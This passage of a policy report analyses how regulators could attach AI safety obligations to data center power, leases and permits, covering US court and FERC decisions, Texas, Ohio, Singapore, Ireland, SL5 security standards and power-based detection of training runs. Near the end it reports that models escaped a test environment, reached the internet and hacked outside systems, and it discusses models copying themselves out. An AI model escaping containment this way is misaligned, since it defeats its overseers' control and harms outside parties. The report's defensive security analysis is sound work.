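Two Supreme Court decisions from 2016 show how the limit on federal authority works in practice. *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (*EPSA*) was about demand response, which means paying customers to use less electricity when supplies are tight. FERC had told grid operators to pay these customers the same wholesale price that power plants received when the reduction saved money overall. A trade group for power producers sued, arguing that FERC was regulating retail customers.

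The Court upheld the rule 6–2. It held that FERC may regulate practices that "directly affect" wholesale rates, and that paying for reduced demand in a wholesale market plainly does. The rule also did not set a retail price. States could bar their customers from taking part, which helped FERC's case.

The Court added two limits. FERC cannot regulate a retail sale, no matter how strongly the sale affects wholesale prices. It also cannot regulate something that affects those prices only indirectly. The markets for steel, fuel and labor all affect the cost of electricity, so counting indirect effects would let FERC regulate almost anything.

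*EPSA* supports setting conditions on data centers that choose to participate in a wholesale market. If a data center wants payment for cutting its demand, FERC could let the grid operator require secure load-management software, because the cut depends on that software. But the theft of model weights affects wholesale electricity prices even less directly than the price of steel does, so a rule on weight protection would probably fail the "directly affect" test even if nobody objected that it intruded on state authority.

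### *Hughes v. Talen*

*Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* concerned a state that had intruded on federal authority. Maryland wanted a new gas plant and thought PJM's auction prices were too low to attract one. It chose a developer and made local utilities sign a 20-year contract that guaranteed the developer a fixed price. The developer had to sell its capacity in PJM's auction to receive the guarantee. If the auction price was lower than the guaranteed price, the utilities paid the difference, and if it was higher, the developer paid them.

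The Court unanimously struck down the program because FERC had approved the auction as the way to set the wholesale price, and Maryland had in effect replaced that price with its own. But the ruling was narrow. States could still encourage new plants through tax incentives, land grants, direct subsidies or state-owned generation, as long as the support was not tied to participation in the wholesale market.

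A state that wants AI safety terms therefore has to choose its incentive carefully. Suppose Maryland guaranteed a wholesale price to the power plant beside a data center, on condition that the plant won PJM's auction and the data center let the state test its models. The guarantee would fail under *Talen*, even if the testing was worthwhile. *Talen* would not prevent Maryland from offering a property tax break or faster state permits in return for the same tests.

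### PJM's two cases

FERC's decisions on PJM apply the same line to data centers. On 18 December 2025 it ruled that PJM's tariff was unreasonable because it lacked clear terms for data centers and other customers co-located with power plants. It ordered PJM to create three transmission services for the utilities and other eligible customers that serve them:

- **Interim service** provides power when the grid has some to spare, until PJM finishes the upgrades needed for full service.
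- **Firm contract demand** guarantees a fixed amount of grid power and forbids the customer to draw more.
- **Non-firm contract demand** provides grid power only when transmission capacity is available and there is no emergency.

Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) cites the order's example of a 1,000-megawatt campus with 900 megawatts of generation beside it. The campus could buy just 100 megawatts of firm service, and PJM would plan transmission and capacity for only that amount.

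Either kind of contract demand already requires the data center to have its own meter and a protection scheme that limits how much power it takes from the grid. FERC can therefore use the terms of a transmission service to set requirements for equipment at a data center, at least when that equipment controls the flow of power. A requirement to protect that equipment from hackers would be a small addition.

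The commission affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales, retail rate design, the siting of generators and the generation mix, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. States also decide how the transmission costs are passed on to individual retail customers, as Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* notes.

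PJM's next plan, proposed in August 2026, went further. It would create an "Interim Resource Adequacy Service" for new customers of 50 megawatts or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027. PJM would call for cuts from these customers before using its emergency demand-response programs, and would pay them half the penalty rate in those programs. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that PJM acknowledged it could not switch off individual sites and would rely on utilities and states to do so.

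FERC rejected the plan on 9 October, along with PJM's "bring your own" capacity rules. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* quotes FERC's reasons. Several provisions appeared to place obligations directly on large customers, most of which buy at retail. Others appeared to decide which retail customers would lose power, and the payment for cuts appeared to set a retail rate. The plan also appeared to discriminate against large loads.

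Some commissioners supported the goal. According to Fox 32 Chicago, David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do, but that state regulators should write the rules. FERC did approve PJM's registry of large customers, which does not involve cutting off anyone's power.

PJM may not be able to refuse a data center that it cannot supply. RTO Insider reports that PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint to establish that PJM has this authority. FERC denied the complaint, saying it was considering the issues in other cases. If a grid operator cannot refuse service, it has little to bargain with except speed and price.

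### What the PJM orders mean for a national condition

The October decision makes it less likely that FERC could impose a single AI safety condition on data centers nationwide. PJM's plan addressed electricity shortages, a core concern of grid operators, and FERC still found that it reached too far into retail service. A duty to protect model weights would have the same problem and a much weaker connection to the grid.

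Calling the duty a condition would not get around the limit on federal authority. PJM had offered data centers a choice between bringing new capacity and accepting early power cuts. FERC objected anyway, because a data center that did neither would still have faced an order about its retail supply.

An optional service looks safer. The December services leave existing full service available, so a customer that dislikes the limits can decline them. FERC could approve a similar fast track that requires the eligible customer to show that the data center's load controls are secure. The utility would then put the requirement in its retail contract, with the state commission's approval where state law requires it. This resembles IFP's interim controls, but a state that objected could refuse to approve the contract terms.

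The October ruling is also limited as a precedent because it came from a regulator, not a court, and FERC hedged its main findings with the word "appear". The Energy Department continues to press for a more active federal role. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes as rare an October filing at FERC in which the department argued that continuous tracking of projects could help charge new generation to the customers responsible for it. But the filing concerned costs, and a federal role in allocating costs would not by itself bring authority over AI security.

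### Texas, public power and cooperatives

Even a lawful FERC condition would not cover large parts of the country. The main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, serves about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. It is largely separate from the grids on either side, so sales and transmission within it do not count as interstate commerce. In its June order, FERC cited wholesale sales in the ERCOT region as an example of what Congress left to the states. OpenAI's Abilene campus is on this grid, so a FERC condition on transmission service would not apply to it, though the Texas utility commission could set terms under state law. Parts of the Panhandle, East Texas and the El Paso area belong to other grids, where FERC's ordinary rules apply.

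Section 201(f) creates another gap by exempting federal, state and city-owned power agencies from most of the act, along with cooperatives that have federal rural-electrification loans or sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. Public and cooperative utilities together serve roughly a quarter of US electricity customers. In its June order, FERC left the city utilities of Cleveland and Hamilton, Ohio, and two cooperatives off the list of transmission owners that had to respond. FERC can still review what these utilities charge through PJM's tariff, which gives it some indirect control, but it could not use that review to dictate how Cleveland's utility deals with a data center in the city.

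A third gap is where one company generates, transmits and sells power as a single retail service, as in much of the Southeast. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2002 that FERC may regulate transmission that a retail customer buys separately. It also accepted FERC's choice to let states regulate transmission bundled into a retail sale. A federal condition on separately sold transmission would do little where data centers cannot buy it.

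NERC's reliability standards have much broader coverage. Section 215 applies in every state except Alaska and Hawaii, including on the ERCOT grid, and it expressly covers the public bodies and cooperatives that section 201(f) otherwise exempts. A NERC standard for grid-facing controls could therefore bind a large campus in Abilene or Cleveland as well as one in Virginia. That reach is a strong reason to put grid cybersecurity duties in a NERC standard, even though the process is slow, and to use FERC's tariffs only as a stopgap.

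### Emergency orders

Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary temporarily exceed some of these limits. During a war, or an emergency such as a power shortage or a sudden rise in demand, the secretary can order connections, generation and deliveries of electricity. This authority extends to Texas, where the Energy Department issued ERCOT an order during the winter storm of February 2021.

The Department of Energy has often used its emergency powers under section 202(c) in PJM. An order of 1 September 2026 told PJM to run specified power plants as needed and let it work with utilities to call on backup generators as a last resort before or during the most serious level of grid emergency, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). A similar order covered 13 to 16 October, when warm weather coincided with plant maintenance. The administration estimates that the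 country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, and data centers own some of it. An emergency order can therefore affect what happens on a data center's own property, which FERC's ordinary powers rarely do.

Emergency orders can also last for months. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days, but the energy secretary can renew it. In 2026 the Department of Energy kept two units at the Eddystone power station in Pennsylvania available from 24 February to 24 May, then issued a new order for 25 May to 22 August. Environmental and consumer groups have sought rehearing of another 2026 PJM order.

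Such orders would still be a poor basis for AI safety conditions. The secretary must choose steps that meet the emergency and serve the public interest, which covers protecting a generator's controls but not testing a chatbot for biological risks. The secretary could in theory order a temporary connection for a data center, as Anthropic suggested, and attach terms to it. But if the emergency is a shortage of electricity, connecting another gigawatt of demand makes it worse.

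### Could Washington block a state condition?

Because states control retail service, they have more room than FERC to experiment with AI safety terms. The legal risk to those terms comes from federal AI policy rather than electricity law. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to recommend a federal law that would override many of them.

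An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or regulation, or violates the Constitution. The most likely constitutional argument is that the law burdens interstate commerce. A state could defend its condition fairly well if it applied only to data centers seeking power within the state, but less well if it required tests of every model the developer trains anywhere.

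The December order also makes an exception for state laws on AI computing and data center infrastructure. It tells officials not to propose overriding them, other than general permitting reforms. A state rule on backup power or grid costs clearly falls within this exception. A duty to test models is harder to classify, because the state would impose it through a power contract but it would regulate the model.

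Congress could settle whether states can attach AI safety conditions to grid power. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI models and systems, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Under the ban, a utility commission probably could not have required model tests in return for power, because the tests would still have regulated the model. Terms that applied equally to data centers and other large power users, such as smelters, would have been much safer legally.

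A nuclear power case suggests how a court might separate electricity rules from AI safety rules. California had stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but it upheld the California law because it accepted the state's explanation that waste problems could make the plants unreliable and expensive. If Congress took over AI safety in the same way, a state could still require secure load controls to prevent blackouts. It would have trouble defending a requirement to protect model weights, because the main purpose of that requirement is to keep dangerous models from being stolen.

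### Who could attach an obligation

The table applies these limits to the approvals a data center may need, assuming Congress has not overridden state AI laws. The last column refers to AI safety terms, such as protecting model weights or testing models, except in entries that mention grid security.

| Approval | Who could attach an obligation | Would Congress have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of a federal site | The federal agency that manages the land | Probably not, if the terms fit its leasing powers |
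| Zoning and building permits | City, county or state | No, but state law may have to change |
| Retail power service | State utility commission | No, but the commission may need new powers from its legislature |
| Power from a city-owned utility or cooperative | The city or the cooperative's board, within state law | No |
| Interstate transmission service | FERC, through the tariff of a utility or grid operator | Probably not for grid security; yes for model testing and probably for weight protection |
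| Connection to the main Texas grid | Texas | Not for a state condition; yes for a FERC tariff condition |
| NERC reliability standard | NERC and FERC, including in Texas and for public power | Not for grid security; yes for model testing and probably for weight protection |
| Emergency connection under section 202(c) | Energy secretary | Yes, for any lasting obligation |
| Air permit for on-site generation | State or local air agency, under federal and state law | Yes for a federal AI term; a state would need its own law |
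| One AI safety condition for every large data center | Congress | Yes |

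## What have states and other countries required in return for power?

States control most retail power service, and some have made data centers accept obligations in return for a connection. No US state is publicly known to have made power, tax relief or siting depend on protecting model weights, testing models or reporting on AI training. The conditions in Texas, Ohio, Singapore and Ireland concern cost, efficiency and the supply of electricity. Local governments in China have reportedly used cheap power to pursue an AI policy goal other than safety, the promotion of Chinese AI chips.

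### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 on 20 June 2025, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law covers large customers on the grid run by ERCOT. The main threshold is 75 megawatts, though the state utility commission can lower it, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6*. Any frontier AI data center that uses the grid would be well above that threshold.

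The bill included a disclosure rule to expose duplicate requests. According to a Texas Legislature committee analysis, a customer must tell its utility about any similar request in Texas that could lead the customer to change, delay or withdraw its current one. The customer may withhold or anonymise sensitive details. A utility can't see what a developer has filed elsewhere, so the rule relies on developers' honesty unless someone compares the filings.

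The law also requires data centers and other large, non-critical customers on the transmission grid to accept power cuts during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders utilities to cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout. Utility Dive reports that customers of 75 megawatts or more can join a voluntary program to reduce demand or switch to backup power before such cuts are needed. Participants get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay off for the whole emergency, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

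A data center that wants to draw power next to an existing power plant needs the commission's approval, and the commission can attach conditions. If the commission does not act on the reliability study, the project is approved by default. The commission is required to review permanent conditions only once every five years. Both rules would work poorly for AI safety, because an agency without enough AI experts could miss its deadline and let a project through, and a five-year-old security standard would probably be out of date.

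The commission enforces the law and has significant discretion in doing so, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Curtailment is easy to check because a meter shows whether a customer has reduced its demand. The law does not seem to have driven developers away. By August 2026, large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. But many of those projects will never be built, and a request for power doesn't show that a developer will obey an order to cut its use.

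### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose who owned and controlled each project, its financing and tax incentives, its expected power and water use, and their plans to limit noise and other local effects. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", a study to determine how much power each project in the first group could get.

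Governor Abbott wrote that any project that failed to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid" (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). The order did not affect projects that bring their own power or sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso. More than 1,800 projects were waiting for a connection, but *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reported that about 300 large data centers faced delays. ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026), so the governor was partly adding requirements to existing work.

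On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to permits from the state's environmental agency. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that the agency was then to approve only audited projects that followed his directives. In October, campaigners noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits despite the order. It then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants file on paper.

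Only about 7 percent of companies had answered the state's earlier, voluntary survey. In the audit, ERCOT had received responses from 93 percent of 465 projects by 5 November. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because one counts companies and the other counts projects, and political pressure on the industry had grown in between. The increase is still good evidence that developers will answer questions when a grid connection depends on it, though it doesn't show whether their answers were true.

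Enforcement is harder to judge. The environmental agency resumed its reviews in November after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the whole audit as complete, but ERCOT had not published its findings and planned to present them on 10 December, which matches the target in Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. It is unclear whether the pause on grid connections has also ended. SpaceX has already received an air permit for a $24 billion data center, but no project is publicly known to have lost its connection for failing the audit.

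The terms could soon change again. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and promised to keep data center approvals paused until the legislature passes stricter laws.

### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centers when requests reached 30 gigawatts from 50 customers, according to Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. On 9 July 2025 the state utility commission ordered it to resume under a special tariff. The terms in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* apply to new data centers of 25 megawatts or more:

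- The developer must control the site and pay up to $100,000 for a study.
- The contract runs for a build-up period of up to four years, plus eight more.
- The customer pays for most of its contracted capacity even if it uses less. A 1-gigawatt campus at full contract capacity would pay for at least 850 megawatts.
- A customer without a strong credit rating and large cash reserves must provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the whole contract.
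- To leave early, the customer must wait until five years after the build-up period and then pay another three years of minimum charges.

AEP Ohio counts all the new facilities at one location together, so a developer cannot avoid the tariff by splitting a campus into several facilities of less than 25 megawatts.

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio imposed these terms even though the largest technology companies wanted less strict ones. Its *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) lists Microsoft, Google and Amazon's data center company among the backers of a rival settlement. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, signed the stricter settlement and argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rival version would have moved more of the cost to households.

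Many developers then dropped out. Developers paid for studies of about 13 gigawatts at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, and signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts. AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the 30-gigawatt figure was speculation from the start, and it has joined a challenge to the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The association argues that a utility should not be able to single out one industry, and developers could make the same argument against an AI safety condition.

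The figures show that developers will sign for several gigawatts on terms their industry opposed, but not how many serious developers went elsewhere. Customers for another 12.2 gigawatts signed before the tariff took effect and are exempt for now.

### Singapore's competition for capacity

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since handed out capacity through competitions. In the pilot round, applicants had to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, according to ITPro's *Singapore relaxes its grip on data centre industry with sustainability pilot*. This ratio divides all the energy a data center uses by the energy that reaches its computers, so a lower number means less waste. In July 2023, the government awarded 80 megawatts in that round.

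The second round opened in December 2025 with stricter terms, set out in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). The ratio fell to 1.25, and winners had to earn the top grade of a green building certificate and get at least half of their power from approved green sources. Applicants also had to describe their planned investment, research and training, and explain how they would strengthen Singapore as a "trusted hub" for AI. None of the criteria cover the security or testing of AI models.

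More than 20 applicants competed. On 21 August 2026 Singapore's government chose Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, which will get 50 megawatts each (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). All four promised to exceed the minimum sustainability requirements, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. Scarcity seems to have led bidders to offer more than the government required.

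Singapore set minimums, so a rich applicant can't make up for poor energy efficiency, whereas Biden's order set no minimum level of security for its competition. Officials can check for the certificate, but the published criteria include no penalty for a winner that misses its targets. The awards are still provisional, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected*, so it is too early to know whether the winners will keep their promises.

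### Ireland's connection policy

Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the CRU, told the grid companies to connect a data center only if the connection was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* calls the result a de facto moratorium.

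The CRU replaced it on 12 December 2025 with a policy meant to balance supply risks, grid limits and carbon targets, according to the law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The strictest terms apply at about 10 megawatts and above, a low threshold by American standards. A large data center must provide new generation or storage that can cover all of its demand, and must offer that power to the wholesale market, which the Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) describes as supplying homes and businesses too. The developer must also add renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the data center's annual use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

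In Ireland, a large data center cannot draw more power from the grid until the matching generation is built and connected, according to Mondaq's *Ireland’s Data Centre Connections*. The regulator can therefore enforce the requirement by withholding the extra power, without having to shut down a finished campus.

Ireland has also considered a milder penalty for existing sites. EirGrid, the grid operator, wants data centers to stay connected during brief voltage drops, because the system could become unstable if more than 900 megawatts of demand disappeared at once. Most large customers can't yet do this. Under the proposal described in Mondaq's *New Requirements For Transmission-connected Demand Facilities*, data centers could get a 24-month exemption if they submitted a compliance plan and reported progress every three months. Until they complied, EirGrid would cap their monthly demand.

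The new connection policy applies only to recent applications, so there is little evidence yet of compliance. Developers still want to build. The CRU calculates that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large power plants, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The data centers would pay less for gas if they accepted possible interruptions to their supply.

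The policy has also reached the High Court, where the CRU denies that it broke climate law. Its lawyers argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). A regulator that makes that argument would struggle to justify requiring tests of AI models, as would FERC in the United States.

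### Cheap power for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering subsidies that cut some large data centers' power bills by up to half. Only data centers that used Chinese chips qualified. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the exact terms are uncertain.

ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies had reportedly complained that Chinese chips needed more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. The subsidy therefore compensated them for the main running cost of meeting the condition. It is not publicly known who inspects the chips or whether any data center has lost its subsidy. The subsidy's effect on chip purchases is hard to isolate because Beijing was separately pressing companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips.

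This is the clearest case of a government using the terms of electricity supply to influence what happens inside an AI data center. Biden's order had a similar aim in requiring tenants to buy some American-made processors. But a discount on electricity is a much weaker incentive than an early connection. Based on IFP's estimate of electricity's share of costs in the US, halving the bill saves only about 2.5 percent of the cost of owning an AI data center, though it would save more with less efficient chips.

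### How closely do these conditions resemble AI safety obligations?

| Measure | Nearest AI safety obligation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Texas audit | Reporting planned training runs and investors | Texas asked about owners, but not about models |
| Texas curtailment rule | Securing the software that controls a site's demand | The duty is to cut demand, and the law's main terms do not cover hacking |
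| AEP Ohio's tariff | Posting collateral against a security breach | An unpaid bill is much easier to measure than the harm from a stolen model |
| Singapore's competition | Choosing bidders partly for their model security | Bidders competed on efficiency, green power and economic value |
| Ireland's connection policy | Passing a security inspection before getting more power | Inspectors can see a power plant more easily than a gap in a network's defenses |
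| Chinese subsidies | Using approved, secure hardware | The aim is to support Chinese chipmakers |

The Texas audit would be the easiest to adapt. Regulators could also ask whether a site will train frontier models and which security standard it will meet. ERCOT would need outside help to check the answers, since its expertise is in electricity. A requirement to protect model weights would be harder to add to any of these measures, because a data center's electricity use doesn't show whether someone has copied a model.

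Some states have AI safety laws, but those laws don't depend on where a developer gets its power. States might find it simpler to attach safety terms to tax breaks, since a legislature can choose what it wants in return for them. In Texas, however, Governor Greg Abbott said the next legislative session would work to "eliminate any financial incentives for data centers", and some lawmakers have proposed removing the tax breaks. That would save public money, but the state could no longer offer the tax breaks in return for stronger model security.

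## Which AI safety obligations can a site condition carry?

Site conditions work best for obligations that concern the building and the people who run it, because a landlord or utility controls the site. They work much less well for limits on how a developer uses or releases a finished AI model, because the model is a set of files that the developer can copy anywhere, and its use and release usually happen elsewhere.

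### The building, the operator, the developer and the model

| Obligation | What it mainly concerns | How well a site condition fits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded premises | The building | Well, because an inspector can check walls, doors and guards |
| Hardened networks | The operator | Well at the site, but connected offices need matching rules |
| Staff vetting | The operator and the developer | Well for people who enter the building, less well for remote engineers |
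| Protection of weights | The model | Well until the developer copies the weights elsewhere |
| Reports on large training runs | The developer | Well for runs at the site, but not for runs elsewhere |
| Incident reports | The operator and the developer | Well for break-ins, poorly for misuse by customers |
| Pre-release testing | The model | Only if the developer signs, and the tests can take place anywhere |
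| Limits on deployment | The developer | Poorly, because the model may run elsewhere |

Network security and staff vetting extend beyond the data center site. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires every system that can reach protected models over a network to be inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area with controlled entrances. Red Zones can include remote offices, and the draft gives San Francisco as an example. A federal agency that leased land in Idaho for an SL5 data center might therefore have to set rules for an office in California.

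Under the draft, only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A federal landlord might be able to arrange that help, but an electric utility could not.

Weights are easier to protect at a site than ideas are. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. An operator can also slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the building. With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights over the network would take about 23 days.

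The methods behind a model are much harder to contain than its weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's knowledge, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. Even a lease that protected the weights perfectly would do little to stop a rival from learning how to train a similar model.

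An incident can also involve more than one company. The operator would notice a break-in, but the developer would be more likely to notice dangerous behavior by a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into outside systems. CNAS called it the first publicly known incident of its kind. Stronger network isolation at a site could make such an escape harder. Thiergart and colleagues note that defenses against state hackers overlap substantially with defenses against a model that tries to copy itself out.

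How a lease could require model testing and limit releases depends on who signs it. If the tenant is an AI developer, an agency could ask it not to release any model trained at the site until CAISI has finished testing it. If the tenant is a contractor such as Amentum, it would have to pass that term on to its customers. The agency would easily notice a public release, but it might never learn that a developer was using an untested model internally.

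### A model that leaves the site

A developer could lease a federal site and train a model there. It could then copy the weights to a cloud company's private data centers, serve customers from those and delete the copy at the federal site. Under Biden's revoked order, as printed in the Federal Register, some obligations would then have continued and others would have ended.

| Term in the order | Wording that sets its reach | After the move |
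|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Weights "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site" | Probably still apply, because the developer created the weights at the site |
| Research and evaluations with AISI | Models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site" | Still cover the model, if the developer owned or operated the data center |
| Disclosure of investors | Models "operating in" the site's AI infrastructure | Ends for this model |
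| Recurring national-security assessments | Models "developed on Federal sites" | Continue |
| Government access to models | The same models | Continues |

The word "developed" matters most because, if the security term had covered only weights "stored at the site", the developer could have ended the obligation by deleting its last copy there. The security and evaluation terms also apply "in the course of work performed on the site", which could cover a copy that an engineer keeps at an office while working on a training run.

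Even under this broad wording, the government could not have held the cloud company to the security standards directly, because the company never signed the lease. The developer would have had to put the standards in its own contract with the cloud company. The government would also have needed access to the private data centers to check compliance, but the order's terms did not expressly provide for that access.

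Developers often modify a model after training, and the order did not specify whether a version modified at a private data center still counted as a model developed at the site. A developer could also use the original model's answers to train a smaller one elsewhere. A future lease could close these gaps by covering every copy of the original model's weights and every model derived from the original, wherever the tenant or its contractors keep them.

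But a clause that broad would make the deal much less attractive. If every later model counted as a descendant of the first, a single lease could impose obligations on most of the developer's business for years. The cost of security, C in the participation condition, would then include securing every data center that served the model. The obligations might sensibly end when the model falls well behind the state of the art, or when the developer lawfully publishes its weights.

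The strictest option is to let weights leave a site only for a building with equal security. The draft SL5 standard works roughly this way. It keeps systems with direct access to the weights in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and it requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Such a condition would suit a model that the developer uses only for its own research, which is a primary use the draft is designed for. A developer that wants to sell the model to millions of people would struggle to accept it.

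### How achievable are SL4 and SL5?

Both SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop state hackers, with SL4 covering routine operations and SL5 covering those given top priority. RAND estimates that leading states can mount more than 100 routine operations a year, while only a handful of operations get top priority.

The SL4 measures include isolated storage for model weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security, and confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a chip is using it. For SL5, RAND raises the number of layers to eight and adds a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive classified information.

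In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limits on outgoing data work. An agency that wrote "SL5" into a lease would therefore also need to specify the measures it expected.

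Specialists have since made progress on the design. The SL5 Task Force, which published the draft standard, started in March 2025 and has about 100 people in its technical group, including security engineers from leading AI companies. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about data centers that only run finished models. It argues that developers could build them to SL5 now with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. But these data centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its conclusion doesn't extend to a gigawatt campus where researchers change the training code every day.

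Current chips lack some of the necessary security features, and no landlord can add them. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their memory protection, and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. A tenant would have to persuade a chipmaker to add the missing features, which could take years.

Cost estimates are scarce. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects building full-scale SL5 facilities to require "tens of billions in funding". An ordinary campus such as Abilene already costs about $32 billion, so this figure doesn't show how much of the total would pay for security. It therefore can't be used to test the earlier 1-gigawatt example's assumption that extra security adds 5 percent. There is no comparable public estimate for SL4.

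Nevo wants the government to start with a feasibility study and small prototypes that run models but don't train them. The government would then own the full-scale sites, and partnerships with private companies would operate them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. This would give the government more control than a lease, but taxpayers would probably pay more of the cost.

### Why the condition should come before construction

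Timing matters because the draft SL5 standard's requirements for a Red Zone would be very expensive to add to a finished building full of working chips. A Red Zone needs an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding to keep radio signals from leaking out. The standard forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and every opening for power, cooling and fire protection must preserve the barrier.

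The rules for Red Zones draw on the government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. A developer that met the Army's preference for buildings suited to classified work would therefore be closer to meeting SL5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified work, current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaked signals.

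An agency could include these requirements when it invites proposals, so that bidders could price them and adjust their designs. If it waited until lease negotiations, a bidder might already have ordered equipment. CNAS also suggested that the Energy Department explore joint security research with the companies on its sites. This research would be easier to plan before construction.

Agencies also have more guidance than they did when Biden signed his order. In July 2026, NIST (2026) held a workshop that included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for AI data center security. According to a law-firm alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST has also released a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centers and the gaps in their security. The analysis includes basic recommendations, but a lease would need more specific requirements.

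An agency could let a site open before it reaches SL5. It could require the developer to build the shielding, controlled entrances and separate network rooms from the start, then add the stricter staff and software rules once a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. The developer could work at normal speed until then. This is close to the task force's aim of keeping the option of SL5 open.

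### Can power use reveal training?

If a lease requires reports on large training runs, the agency needs a way to check them, and the data center's power use may provide one. During training, chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Chips that serve customers handle requests that start and finish at different times, so their power use has no regular rhythm.

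In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that looks for this rhythm in a whole site's power use. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so they adapted a sonar method that follows a changing signal. They tested the detector on simulated five-minute recordings in which one large job accounted for 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings that contained no training run.

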